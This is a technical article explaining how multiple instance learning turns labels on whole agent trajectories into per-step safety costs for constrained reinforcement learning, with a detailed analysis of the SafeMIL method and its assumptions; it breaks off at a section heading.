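# Learning which steps are risky from labels on whole trajectories: multiple instance learning of safety costs

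## Costs, constraints and labels on whole trajectories

Multiple instance learning of safety costs is a method for training AI agents to act safely when people can judge an agent's behaviour only as a whole. An agent here is a program that acts over many small steps, such as one that steers a car, moves a surgical tool or answers a user. A person labels a complete run as dangerous or fine. The method uses many of these labels to estimate a cost for each step, and a training procedure then uses that cost to keep the agent away from risky steps. The method combines two older lines of research. Work on safe reinforcement learning has more or less settled how to use a cost once there is one. Work on multiple instance learning, which grew out of a problem in drug design, studies how to infer the labels of a group's members from labels on the group.

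### States, actions and the cost limit

At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a car, its position, its speed and the colour of the light ahead) and takes an action $a_t$. Together they form a state-action pair, or step for short. A trajectory $\tau$ is one recorded run of the agent. It consists of $T$ steps in order, from $t = 0$ to $t = T-1$, followed by the final state. The agent chooses its actions with a policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

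Each step has a reward $r(s,a)$, which measures progress at the task, such as distance covered, and a nonnegative cost $c(s,a)$, which measures danger or harm. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize total reward. Totals usually include a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward or cost $t$ steps into the run is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps into the run counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

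A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines these pieces into one problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Writing $J_r$ and $J_c$ for the expected totals of reward and cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

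The number $b$ is the cost limit, and a policy that stays within it counts as safe. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, uses this framework for Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles and forbidden areas. Each step costs 1 if it involves an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. A run lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, without discounting, so a safe policy may do something unsafe in one step out of forty, on average. Because the limit applies to the average over runs, a policy with no unsafe steps in nine runs out of ten and 250 in the tenth still counts as safe. Some stricter versions cap the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, but the usual choice is to limit the expected total.

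Ray and colleagues argue against subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, because a designer cannot know beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A designer can, however, state a limit before training starts.

### The Lagrangian method

Most methods still end up subtracting a penalty, but they let the training process find its size. The Lagrangian method introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and replaces the constrained problem with

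$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The second moves the multiplier, in the form that *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, by

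$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, the current policy incurs a cost of 40, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.02. The excess is 15, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.3 to 0.8. Now take a shortcut that earns 3 extra units of reward at 5 extra units of cost. Before the update it was worth $3 - 0.5 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the policy had a reason to take it. After the update it is worth $3 - 0.8 \times 5 = -1$. If the cost later falls to 20, the multiplier slips back to 0.7 and the policy regains some freedom.

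PPO-Lagrangian, the most common version in this literature, combines the multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small updates. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that it reduced the average excess over the limit to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but kept only about 24% of plain PPO's reward.

The method also works unevenly during training. The multiplier accumulates past costs above the limit, so it keeps rising while the cost is already falling, and the two can oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traced the oscillation to this lag and used update rules from control engineering to damp it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes both the classic rule and the 2020 rule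 as special cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that the basic method does not strictly guarantee staying within the limit until training has converged.

### Why verdicts are easier to get than costs

All of this assumes that someone can supply $c(s,a)$ for every step, which is easy in a simulator with marked hazards but hard on a road. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Travel time is an easy reward to define, but a cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and anything else that might count as unsafe, and people disagree about what does. It would also have to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, so even a finished cost function could take a lot of computation to evaluate in a detailed simulator. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal,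 Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) adds surgical robotics and chatbot toxicity as cases where a cost for each time step is hard to define.

Labels on whole runs often come from data that accumulate in the normal course of events. Vehicle accidents leave records, and chatbot users report toxic conversations without annotating each sentence. Burnwal and colleagues propose to use both as examples of what to avoid. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), which presents a second method, mentions drives in which somebody ran a red light. When people have to judge runs themselves, yes-or-no labels suit them better than numbers. Chirra and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are less consistent when they give numerical feedback.

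An older argument for learning the cost responds to critics of constrained reinforcement learning, who complained that it only moves the problem from the reward to the cost, since a badly written cost is as dangerous as a badly written reward. Ray and colleagues replied that techniques for learning rewards from human data also apply to costs, and conjectured that a learned cost would transfer between tasks more readily than a learned reward. For example, the rule "Do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

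A label on a whole trajectory doesn't identify which steps were unsafe. It gives one bit of information about perhaps a thousand steps, most of them harmless even in a drive that ended badly. Finding the steps responsible is the credit assignment problem, and multiple instance learning is one way to approach it.

### Bags and instances

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with an example about a locksmith. Each office worker has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith wants to know the shape of that key, but the workers hand over their whole key chains and won't say which key is the right one.

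Their real concern was drugs. A drug molecule works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule, and it can take many shapes by rotating its internal bonds. A laboratory can measure whether the molecule is active but not which shape did the binding. The molecule is thus like the key chain and each shape like a key. In the later vocabulary, the molecule is a bag, which carries a visible label, and the shapes are instances, whose labels are hidden. If $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ are the hidden labels, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the standard MIL rule sets the bag label at

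$$Y = \max(y_1, \ldots, y_n).$$

A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise.

Dietterich and colleagues tested the idea on molecules that human subjects had labelled active if they smelled of musk. They described each shape by 166 measurements, mostly distances from the molecule's centre to its surface, and looked for a range on each measurement that distinguished the active shapes. Their best algorithm started from a single shape and grew the ranges until they covered at least one shape of every active molecule and no shape of any inactive one. It predicted 89% of molecules correctly. Algorithms that treated every shape of an active molecule as active did very poorly. The data sets held only 92 and 102 molecules, and the researchers worried about overfitting. The formulation stayed in use longer than the range-based algorithms, and Maron and Lozano-Pérez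 (1997) soon applied it to finding a person in a series of images and to picking stocks.

Drives work in the same way. Let each drive be a bag and each manoeuvre in it an instance, with "positive" meaning risky, and take four drives:

| Drive | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cruise, brake | safe |
| 2 | cruise, overtake | safe |
| 3 | cruise, brake, run red light | risky |
| 4 | cruise, overtake, run red light | risky |

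Under the standard rule, a safe drive contains no risky steps. Drive 1 therefore shows that cruising and braking are safe, and drive 2 shows that overtaking is safe. Drive 3 must contain at least one risky step, and running the red light is the only candidate left. That step also explains why drive 4 is risky. The four drive labels are enough to determine the label of every manoeuvre. Most of this information comes from the safe drives, because a negative label applies to every instance in the bag, while a positive label means only that at least one instance is risky. Without drive 2, we could not tell whether overtaking is risky, because running the red light would be enough to explain drive 4.

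The conclusion also depends on the labelling rule. Suppose the person labelling the drives calls one risky when its total cost exceeds a limit of 1, as in a CMDP. Then a cost of 0.4 for every manoeuvre fits the four labels just as well, since the safe drives total 0.8 and the risky ones 1.2, and the labels no longer single out the red light. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), groups such cases under the collective assumption, where several instances together determine the label. Its example is a traffic jam, where a car is a positive instance but one car does not make a jam. Safety labels can be of either type. A single collision is enough to make a drive risky, whereas driving slightly too close to the car in front may become objectionable only when it goes on for a while.

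### Judging the bag and judging the instance

A model trained on bag labels can be used to predict whether a new drive is risky (bag-level prediction) or which of its steps are (instance-level prediction). A per-step safety cost needs instance-level prediction. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other, so a high score on held-out trajectory labels is poor grounds for trusting a learned cost. If a drive runs three red lights and the model detects only one, it correctly labels the drive risky but assigns no cost to two dangerous steps. A model can also do well on instances and badly on bags. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a model that misclassifies only 1% of the instances in every negative bag, but as a result misclassifies all of those bags. They also report from earlier studies that the best bag classifier is rarely the best instance classifier.

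### Pooling

Modern methods train a neural network that assigns each instance a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, combine the scores into a bag score with a pooling function, and adjust the network until the bag scores agree with the bag labels. Training uses no instance labels. Four pooling functions matter for safety costs, and the table applies them to drives in which every ordinary step scores 0.1 and running a red light scores 0.9.

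| Pooling | Bag score | Safe, 2 steps | Risky, 3 steps | Safe, 100 steps | Risky, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i p_i$ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Sum | $\sum_i p_i$ | 0.20 | 1.10 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Product | $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$ | 0.19 | 0.92 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The maximum is the standard rule itself, and a longer trajectory does not by itself raise or lower it. The mean dilutes one bad step among ninety-nine good ones. The sum behaves like the total cost in a CMDP, so it suits costs that will later be constrained, but many harmless steps can add up to a large total. The product, which the literature calls noisy-or, treats each $p_i$ as the independent probability that a step is unsafe and computes the probability that at least one step is. On long trajectories it approaches 1 unless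 ordinary steps have tiny scores. For a safe drive of 100 steps to score 0.1, each step has to score about 0.001.

Pooling also determines which instances the network learns from. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) examines this for sound recordings, where a ten-second clip is labelled as containing a siren, for example, and the model has to find when it occurs. With maximum pooling, only the highest-scoring moment receives a correction, so the network tends to miss other occurrences. With mean pooling, training pushes up the score of every moment in a positive recording equally, including those without the siren. On one-second segments, maximum pooling found 27.7% of the true events and was right in 49.0% of its detections, while mean pooling found 48.5% and was right in 36.0%. A safety cost trained with the maximum might likewise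 overlook hazards, and one trained with the mean might penalise innocent steps. Wang and colleagues got the best balance between missed events and false detections from a mean that gives higher scores more weight. They also report that the product had failed to locate events in their earlier test.

Maximum pooling can fail more completely. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used MIL to find the faulty step in a language model's mathematical reasoning when the only label is whether the final answer is right. Its instances are prefixes of the reasoning (up to step 1, up to step 2 and so on). The last prefix contains all the steps, so a network can predict the bag label from it alone. With maximum pooling, the network did this and gave meaningful scores only at the end. A weighted mean similar to the one for sound largely fixed the problem, and in one comparison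 it came close to a model trained on labels for every step.

Most pooling functions also ignore the order of the instances, and *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) requires this. For trajectories, this restriction is harmless only if the state already contains whatever matters about the past.

The designer chooses what counts as a bag. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn rewards by treating the trajectory as the bag and its steps as the instances, and they use a sum for pooling. Chirra and colleagues take a similar approach to safety, but their instances are stretches of a trajectory and they use a product for pooling. Burnwal and colleagues, in *SafeMIL*, treat whole trajectories as the instances in a larger bag.

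### Comparisons and imitation

The red-light example had drives that were certainly safe. Often there are none. A company may hold a few trajectories labelled risky and a much larger mixed set of trajectories without safety labels, some of them risky too. Nobody can call a drive from the mixed set safe, but it is reasonable to expect it to be less dangerous, on average, than one from the risky set. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns that expectation into something a network can train on. If trajectory $A$ has total learned cost $C(A)$ and trajectory $B$ has $C(B)$, the modelled probability that $A$ is the riskier is

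$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{C(A)}}{e^{C(A)} + e^{C(B)}}.$$

Costs of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and costs of 4 and 1 give 0.95. Training draws $A$ from the risky set and $B$ from the mixed set, and minimises $-\log P(A \succ B)$, which raises the total cost of $A$ relative to that of $B$. Burnwal and colleagues apply this to pairs of trajectories in *OSIL* and to pairs of bags in *SafeMIL*. The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so for trajectories of equal length, adding the same amount to the cost of every step leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank behaviour without fixing the scale on which a cost limit would have to be set.

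The policy can also come from recorded data. Online learning collects new trajectories as it goes, which for a car or a surgical robot means making mistakes in the world; offline learning uses a fixed dataset only. The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

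over the dataset $D$. This is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as answers, and it needs no reward function as long as the people in the recordings were good at the task. It copies their vices along with their skill. If the recorded drivers ran the light on one approach in ten, a perfect clone does so too. A learned cost can correct this by giving risky recordings less weight in the cloning, which is the approach in *SafeMIL*, or by adding the CMDP constraint to the cloning objective, as in *OSIL*.

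## SafeMIL: learning a cost from bags of trajectories

SafeMIL learns offline from two collections of recorded trajectories, neither of which includes rewards or costs. The smaller collection contains only risky trajectories, which Burnwal and colleagues define as those that earn a high reward but violate the safety constraints. The larger one mixes safe and risky trajectories. SafeMIL uses both to train a network $\hat c_\theta(s,a)$ with weights $\theta$, the learned cost, which gives every step a number between 0 and 1. If the risky trajectories earned low rewards, the network could separate the two collections by skill and learn nothing about danger.

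The experiments cover six simulated tasks, with 50 risky runs and 200 mixed runs for each. In three of them a robot has to move as fast as possible under a speed limit, and in the other three it has to navigate around hazards. The recordings come from the public collection described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which includes the true cost of every run. Most runs last 1,000 steps. Burnwal and colleagues counted a run as risky if its cost was in the top quarter and its reward in the upper half, and as safe if its cost was in the bottom quarter and its reward in the upper half. They then deleted the costs and rewards. The mean totals per run were:

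| Task | Cost, safe runs | Cost, risky runs | Reward, safe runs | Reward, risky runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 12.1 | 324.7 | 2,502 | 2,941 |
| Swimmer-Velocity | 9.9 | 166.6 | 129 | 210 |
| Ant-Velocity | 16.5 | 221.3 | 1,865 | 2,865 |
| Point-Circle2 | 12.0 | 255.1 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Point-Goal1 | 12.0 | 88.0 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Point-Button1 | 12.5 | 174.2 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

Neither collection contains trajectories of middling cost, so the mixed set consists of two groups with very different costs. This makes the problem easier than it would be with a company's driving records. Burnwal and colleagues themselves note in *OSIL* that real-world trajectories typically span a range of safety costs.

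### Safe runs are the positive instances

A MIL method needs some bags in which every instance is certainly negative. In the red-light example these came from the safe drives, which provided most of the information. SafeMIL has no trajectories that are certainly safe, but it has 50 that are certainly risky, so its labels are the reverse of what a reader would expect. Each instance is a whole trajectory, which is positive if it is *safe* and negative if it is risky. A bag of $K$ trajectories from the risky set is therefore negative, and a bag with at least one safe trajectory is positive.

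That leaves the bags drawn from the mixed set. Nobody knows whether any one of them contains a safe run, but the odds are easy to work out, and Lemma 1 of the paper does so. Let $\alpha$ be the share of safe runs in the mixed set. A single random draw is risky with probability $1-\alpha$. The method draws with replacement, so the draws are independent, and all $K$ of them are risky with probability $(1-\alpha)^K$. The bag therefore contains at least one safe run with probability

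$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

If one mixed run in ten is safe, a bag of 8 includes a safe run 57% of the time, and a bag of 64 includes one 99.9% of the time. Even if only one in a hundred is safe, a bag of 128 includes one 72% of the time. So if the bags are large enough, treating every mixed bag as positive is seldom wrong.

The lemma concerns only whole trajectories, and the standard MIL rule treats each trajectory as a single instance, so neither can identify which steps are risky. SafeMIL introduces individual steps in how it scores a bag.

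### The bag score

The score of a bag $B$ is

$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B} C(\tau), \qquad C(\tau)=\hat c_\theta(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,\hat c_\theta(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,\hat c_\theta(s_2,a_2)+\cdots$$

Here $C(\tau)$ is the total discounted learned cost of one run, and the score averages these totals over the bag. Three runs with totals of 9, 10 and 2 give a score of 7. As $K$ grows, the score approaches the expected total learned cost of a run. A CMDP limits the same quantity, but computed with the true cost.

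The order in which runs enter the bag is arbitrary, so it must not affect the score. Burnwal and colleagues derive the form of their score from a theorem in *Deep Sets* (2017), which states that a function of a set does not depend on order if and only if it can be written as $g\big(\sum_x f(x)\big)$ for suitable functions $f$ and $g$. Any function of this form is independent of order because a sum is the same in any order. To prove the converse, *Deep Sets* numbers all possible elements and has $f$ map the $n$th element to $4^{-n}$. Every possible set then has its own sum, and $g$ can map that sum to the original function's value. This proof doesn't cover states made of continuous positions and speeds, because they can't be numbered this way. For those, the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives a slightly weaker result, that functions of this form can approximate any continuous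 order-independent function on sets of a fixed size to any desired accuracy.

SafeMIL doesn't use this generality, however. It takes the simplest functions available, with $f$ as a run's discounted cost divided by $K$ and $g$ leaving the sum unchanged. The score is therefore an average, which is a poor match for the rule that a bag is positive if at least one run in it is risky. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, from which SafeMIL borrows much of its set-up, describes the mean as "definitely a bad MIL pooling" for instance scores. If 127 runs in a bag of 128 are risky and one is safe, the bag is positive by the rule, yet its score is less than 1% below that of a purely risky bag. In SafeMIL's favour, the constraint in a CMDP is also an average over runs, so it is sensible to estimate the mean if the aim is a safety cost. But the MIL label and the score measure different things,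 and the method needs an argument that they agree.

### Testing Theorem 1

That argument is Theorem 1. Assume that risky trajectories have similar cost. Then, for a risky bag $B_n$ and a mixed bag $B_u$,

$$P\big(\text{Score}(B_n) > \text{Score}(B_u)\big) = 1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

The scores here must be computed with the true cost, because an untrained network could rank the bags in any order. The proof follows from Lemma 1 in one line. If every risky run has the same cost, a risky bag's score equals that cost. A mixed bag's average is lower than this if the bag contains at least one lower-cost run, and equal to it if the bag contains no safe runs.

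The proof works only if "similar" means "equal". When the costs of risky runs vary, one safe run in a large bag makes too small a difference to guarantee the order. How much this matters depends on the numbers, and the ones in this example are invented, not taken from the paper. Suppose risky runs cost 10 on average and safe runs 2, both with a standard deviation of 3, and one mixed run in ten is safe. The average mixed run then costs $0.9\times 10+0.1\times 2=9.2$, only 0.8 less than the average risky run. The variance of a risky run is 9, and that of a mixed run is $9 + 0.1\times 0.9\times 8^2 = 14.76$, because the gap between the two groups' averages adds to the spread. For bags of 128, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(9+14.76)/128}\approx 0.43$. If the difference is roughly normally distributed, as averages of many independent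 draws tend to be, it is positive about 97% of the time, whereas the theorem gives more than 99.99%.

The same calculation for the five bag sizes that Burnwal and colleagues tried gives:

| Bag size $K$ | Theorem 1 | With spread (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% |
| 8 | 57% | 68% |
| 16 | 81% | 74% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 128 | above 99.99% | 97% |

For small bags the theorem is too pessimistic. It assumes that two all-risky bags tie, whereas with any spread one of them comes out higher, and half the time it is the right one. For large bags it is too optimistic. Its formula reaches 99% at a bag size of 44, but with spread it takes about 200. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap between the two mean costs, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the general approximation is

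$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{K}\,\alpha\Delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)\Delta^2}}\right).$$

When safe runs are rare, the bag size needed for a given reliability therefore grows as $1/\alpha^2$, whereas the theorem suggests $1/\alpha$. If 1% of mixed runs are safe, the order is right in 58% of pairs of 128-run bags, compared with 50% by chance.

The experiments fit the theorem's assumption better than this, at least for whole runs. In Point-Goal1, for example, the risky runs had an average cost of 88, and the highest cost of any run in the public collection was 100, according to *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Because that maximum is close to the average and all the lower-cost runs were excluded, the risky runs probably differ little from one another in cost compared with the gap of 76 between them and the safe ones.

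Training also does not require every pair to be in the right order. SafeMIL applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of bags, using bag scores in place of trajectory totals. If $D$ is the risky bag's score minus the mixed bag's score, the loss on one pair, $-\log P(B_n \succ B_u)$, equals $\log(1+e^{-D})$. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the risky bag's score is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. Pairs in the wrong order push the network in the wrong direction, but they are a minority and their effects largely cancel. The method needs the risky trajectories to be costlier than the mixed ones on average, which is a much weaker condition than the theorem's. In *OSIL*, Burnwal and colleagues explicitly rely on this weaker condition. They acknowledge that some mixed trajectories are as costly as the risky ones, so a ranking of individual pairs can be false, and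 they report that this did not hurt their results.

### Training on five or ten steps at a time

In practice, each bag contains $K=128$ short segments rather than whole runs. A segment is $H=5$ consecutive steps in the speed-limit tasks and $H=10$ in the navigation tasks. Using segments reduces computation, since the network would have to score 256,000 steps for a pair of bags with 1,000-step runs but only 1,280 for a pair with five-step segments. It also provides more training examples. Fifty runs of 1,000 steps contain nearly 50,000 different five-step segments, though neighbouring ones share four of their five steps.

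The idea has a precedent in T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, summed a learned reward over each demonstration and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of sums. In their simulated-robot tests they had as few as nine demonstrations, so they trained on random 50-step pieces and gave each piece the rank of the run it came from, which they acknowledged makes the labels noisy. With $K=1$, SafeMIL's cost learning is essentially T-REX with the sign reversed. SafeMIL adds the bag and uses much shorter pieces.

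Using shorter segments also changes the effect of the discount. With $\gamma=0.99$ and whole runs, the first 100 steps have 63% of the total weight and everything after step 500 has less than 1%, so a collision late in a run would barely affect the total. Within a ten-step segment, the weights fall only from 1 to 0.91. If the step count restarts with each segment, mistakes late in a run count about as much as early ones.

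The disadvantage is mislabelling, because most of a risky run is harmless and a segment from it may contain nothing dangerous. A cost of 88 in 1,000 steps corresponds to roughly 88 unsafe steps. If these were scattered at random, 40% of ten-step segments would contain none. The real figure is probably higher, since the hazards are areas that take several steps to cross. The "negative" bags then no longer consist of negative instances, so the one certainty that the MIL formulation started from no longer holds.

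Burnwal and colleagues recognise this and argue that the order of the scores can still hold if the bags are big enough, because the score is an average. This is correct for the mean. Apart from small effects at the ends of the run, the expected cost of a random segment of $H$ steps is $H$ times the run's average cost per step, so the risky segments remain costlier on average. But the cost varies far more among segments than among whole runs. We can apply the same normal approximation as before to the Point-Goal1 figures, ignoring the discount. If half of the mixed runs are safe, a risky bag of 128 ten-step segments outscores a mixed one more than 99.9% of the time when unsafe steps are scattered at random, and about 89% of the time when they come in long blocks. If only a tenth of the mixed runs are safe, the figures fall to 76% and 59%. Burnwal and colleagues do not state the share of safe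 runs in their mixed sets, so we can't tell which figure is closest to their actual training. Whatever the share, the probability in Theorem 1 no longer describes the procedure, which repeatedly compares two noisy averages.

### What very large bags teach

Since everything rests on the averages, it helps to ask what cost the network would learn if the noise disappeared. Let the bags be very large and ignore the discount. Write $d_R(s,a)$ for the average number of times that a step occurs in a risky trajectory, and $d_S$ and $d_M$ for the same count in safe and mixed trajectories. (In tasks with continuous states no step recurs exactly, and the counts become densities.) Each bag score settles at its expected value, and the difference between them is

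$$D=\sum_{s,a}\big(d_R(s,a)-d_M(s,a)\big)\,\hat c_\theta(s,a).$$

A share $\alpha$ of the mixed runs is safe. If the rest resemble the labelled risky runs, then $d_M=(1-\alpha)\,d_R+\alpha\,d_S$, and substituting gives

$$D=\alpha\sum_{s,a}\big(d_R(s,a)-d_S(s,a)\big)\,\hat c_\theta(s,a).$$

The loss $\log(1+e^{-D})$ falls as $D$ rises, so the best cost is the one that maximizes $D$. Each step contributes its own term to the sum, so we can choose the best value for each step separately. If a step is more frequent in risky trajectories than in safe ones, its coefficient is positive and its best cost is 1, the maximum. If it is less frequent, its best cost is 0, and if the two frequencies are equal, any value works. The network's output can approach 0 and 1 but never reaches them. With very large bags, SafeMIL's best cost therefore shows only whether a step is more common in risky trajectories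 than in safe ones, not how much more common. Chirra and colleagues arrive at a similar rule from a different loss.

This restates a familiar fact about total variation, a measure of the distance between two distributions. As the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, total variation is the largest difference in mean that any function with values from 0 to 1 can produce. The function that achieves it is 1 where the first distribution is larger and 0 elsewhere. For segments of $H$ steps, the maximum of $D$ is therefore $\alpha H$ times the total variation between the steps of risky and safe runs. With $H=5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $D$ cannot exceed 0.5, so even a perfectly trained cost would give the risky bag at most a 62% probability of being the riskier one.

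Small bags would produce more graded costs. In the extreme case of one single-step segment per bag, the loss compares one risky step with one mixed step, and the best score, apart from the restriction to values between 0 and 1, is $\log(d_R/d_M)$ plus a constant. A step three times as common among the risky runs as in the mixed set would then get a higher cost than one twice as common, a distinction that is lost with large bags. At $K=128$ and $H=5$, the random part of $D$ has a standard deviation of at most about 0.31, whatever the costs, so the large-bag result should be a reasonable guide to the settings in the paper, except for steps that are almost equally common in the two collections.

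It may seem surprising that a comparison with the *mixed* set ends up as a comparison with the *safe* runs, which nobody has identified. Physicists have used the same effect. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, wanted to distinguish particle jets produced by quarks from jets produced by gluons, when real collisions yield only samples that mix the two in different proportions. They proved that the best classifier for telling one mixture from the other is also the best for telling quarks from gluons, even if the proportions are unknown. In SafeMIL's case one "mixture" is purely risky. If $L=d_R/d_S$ is the ratio that one would like to know, the ratio that the data provide is

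$$\frac{d_R}{d_M}=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha/L},$$

which rises with $L$ and equals 1 exactly when $L$ does. The unknown $\alpha$ affects how strong the signal is, but not which steps fall on which side of the line.

Metodiev and colleagues attach conditions to their result, and two of them apply here. It holds only in the limit of unlimited data. Bags of any size drawn from the same 50 risky runs reflect the habits of those 50, and a manoeuvre that appears in two of them by chance can look risky. The second condition is that the samples differ in their proportions and in nothing else, so the labelled risky runs must be typical of the risky runs in the mixed set. In the experiments they were, since both came from the same quarter of the same data. Accident records offer no such guarantee. If $d_{R'}$ describes the risky runs within the mixed set, the coefficient of each step's cost becomes

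$$\alpha\,(d_R-d_S)+(1-\alpha)\,(d_R-d_{R'}).$$

The first term is the intended comparison. The second is the bias from how the risky set was collected, and it has nine times the weight of the first when one mixed run in ten is safe. Suppose the risky set consists of drives that led to insurance claims, and most of these took place at night, while the unreported dangerous drives took place at all hours. The network could then learn mainly that darkness is risky.

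If the mixed set also includes a third kind of run, with medium cost, the large-bag rule compares risky runs with the average of all the others, which further blurs the result. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini, 2026) extends the physicists' theorem to more than two classes, but it works with several different mixtures, and SafeMIL has only two collections.

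### Association and cause

Even with unlimited and unbiased data, the learned cost measures association. A step gets a high cost because it keeps company with risky trajectories, whether or not it did any harm. Here is an invented example with four kinds of step, counted per 100 steps of driving:

| Step | Risky runs | Safe runs | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 78 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
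| Braking hard | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Following too closely | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hard braking is harmless here and often the right response to danger, but reckless drivers need to do it more often, so it gets a learned cost of 1. Following too closely is dangerous but slightly more common among the drivers who count as safe, so it gets a cost of 0. The safe runs in the experiments also contained unsafe steps, with an average cost of about 12. The learned cost totals 18 for a risky run and 4 for a safe one, whereas the true totals are 14 and 6. The learned cost therefore separates the two groups better than the true cost does, even though it is wrong about two of the four kinds of step. Checking how well the cost ranks trajectories cannot reveal this kind of error, and training favours it because the loss rewards only separation.

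Reward is one likely source of such errors. In the experiments, the risky runs had higher rewards than the safe ones in every task, and about 50% higher in Swimmer-Velocity and Ant-Velocity, even though both groups were selected from the upper half by reward. Moving fast but within the speed limit may well be more common in runs that also broke the limit. If so, the large-bag rule gives it a cost of 1, and the learned cost penalises some of the behaviour that makes the agent good at its task.

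Experiments with learned rewards suggest that the danger is real. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted the Bradley-Terry model to about 52,000 comparisons of simulated robot runs, then trained policies to maximise the learned reward. One robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the learned reward ranked 92.8% of pairs correctly, but its policy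 succeeded in about 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for the policy trained on the true reward.

SafeMIL is less exposed to the worst of this because its policy imitates recorded behaviour and uses the learned cost only to weight each recording, whereas training pushed those other policies toward states that the comparisons had never covered. But the mistaken association arises in the same way, from the same kind of loss. In a third task, where a robot arm reaches for a target, Tien and colleagues found that performance improved almost steadily as they removed irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, from the network's input. They also recommend collecting data that cover more situations and asking people about the cases that remain ambiguous. A designer who uses SafeMIL can choose the inputs with care, but can't collect new data, such as a drive in which somebody brakes hard and nothing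 else goes wrong, because the setting is offline.

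## SafeMIL: from the learned cost to a policy, and the test results

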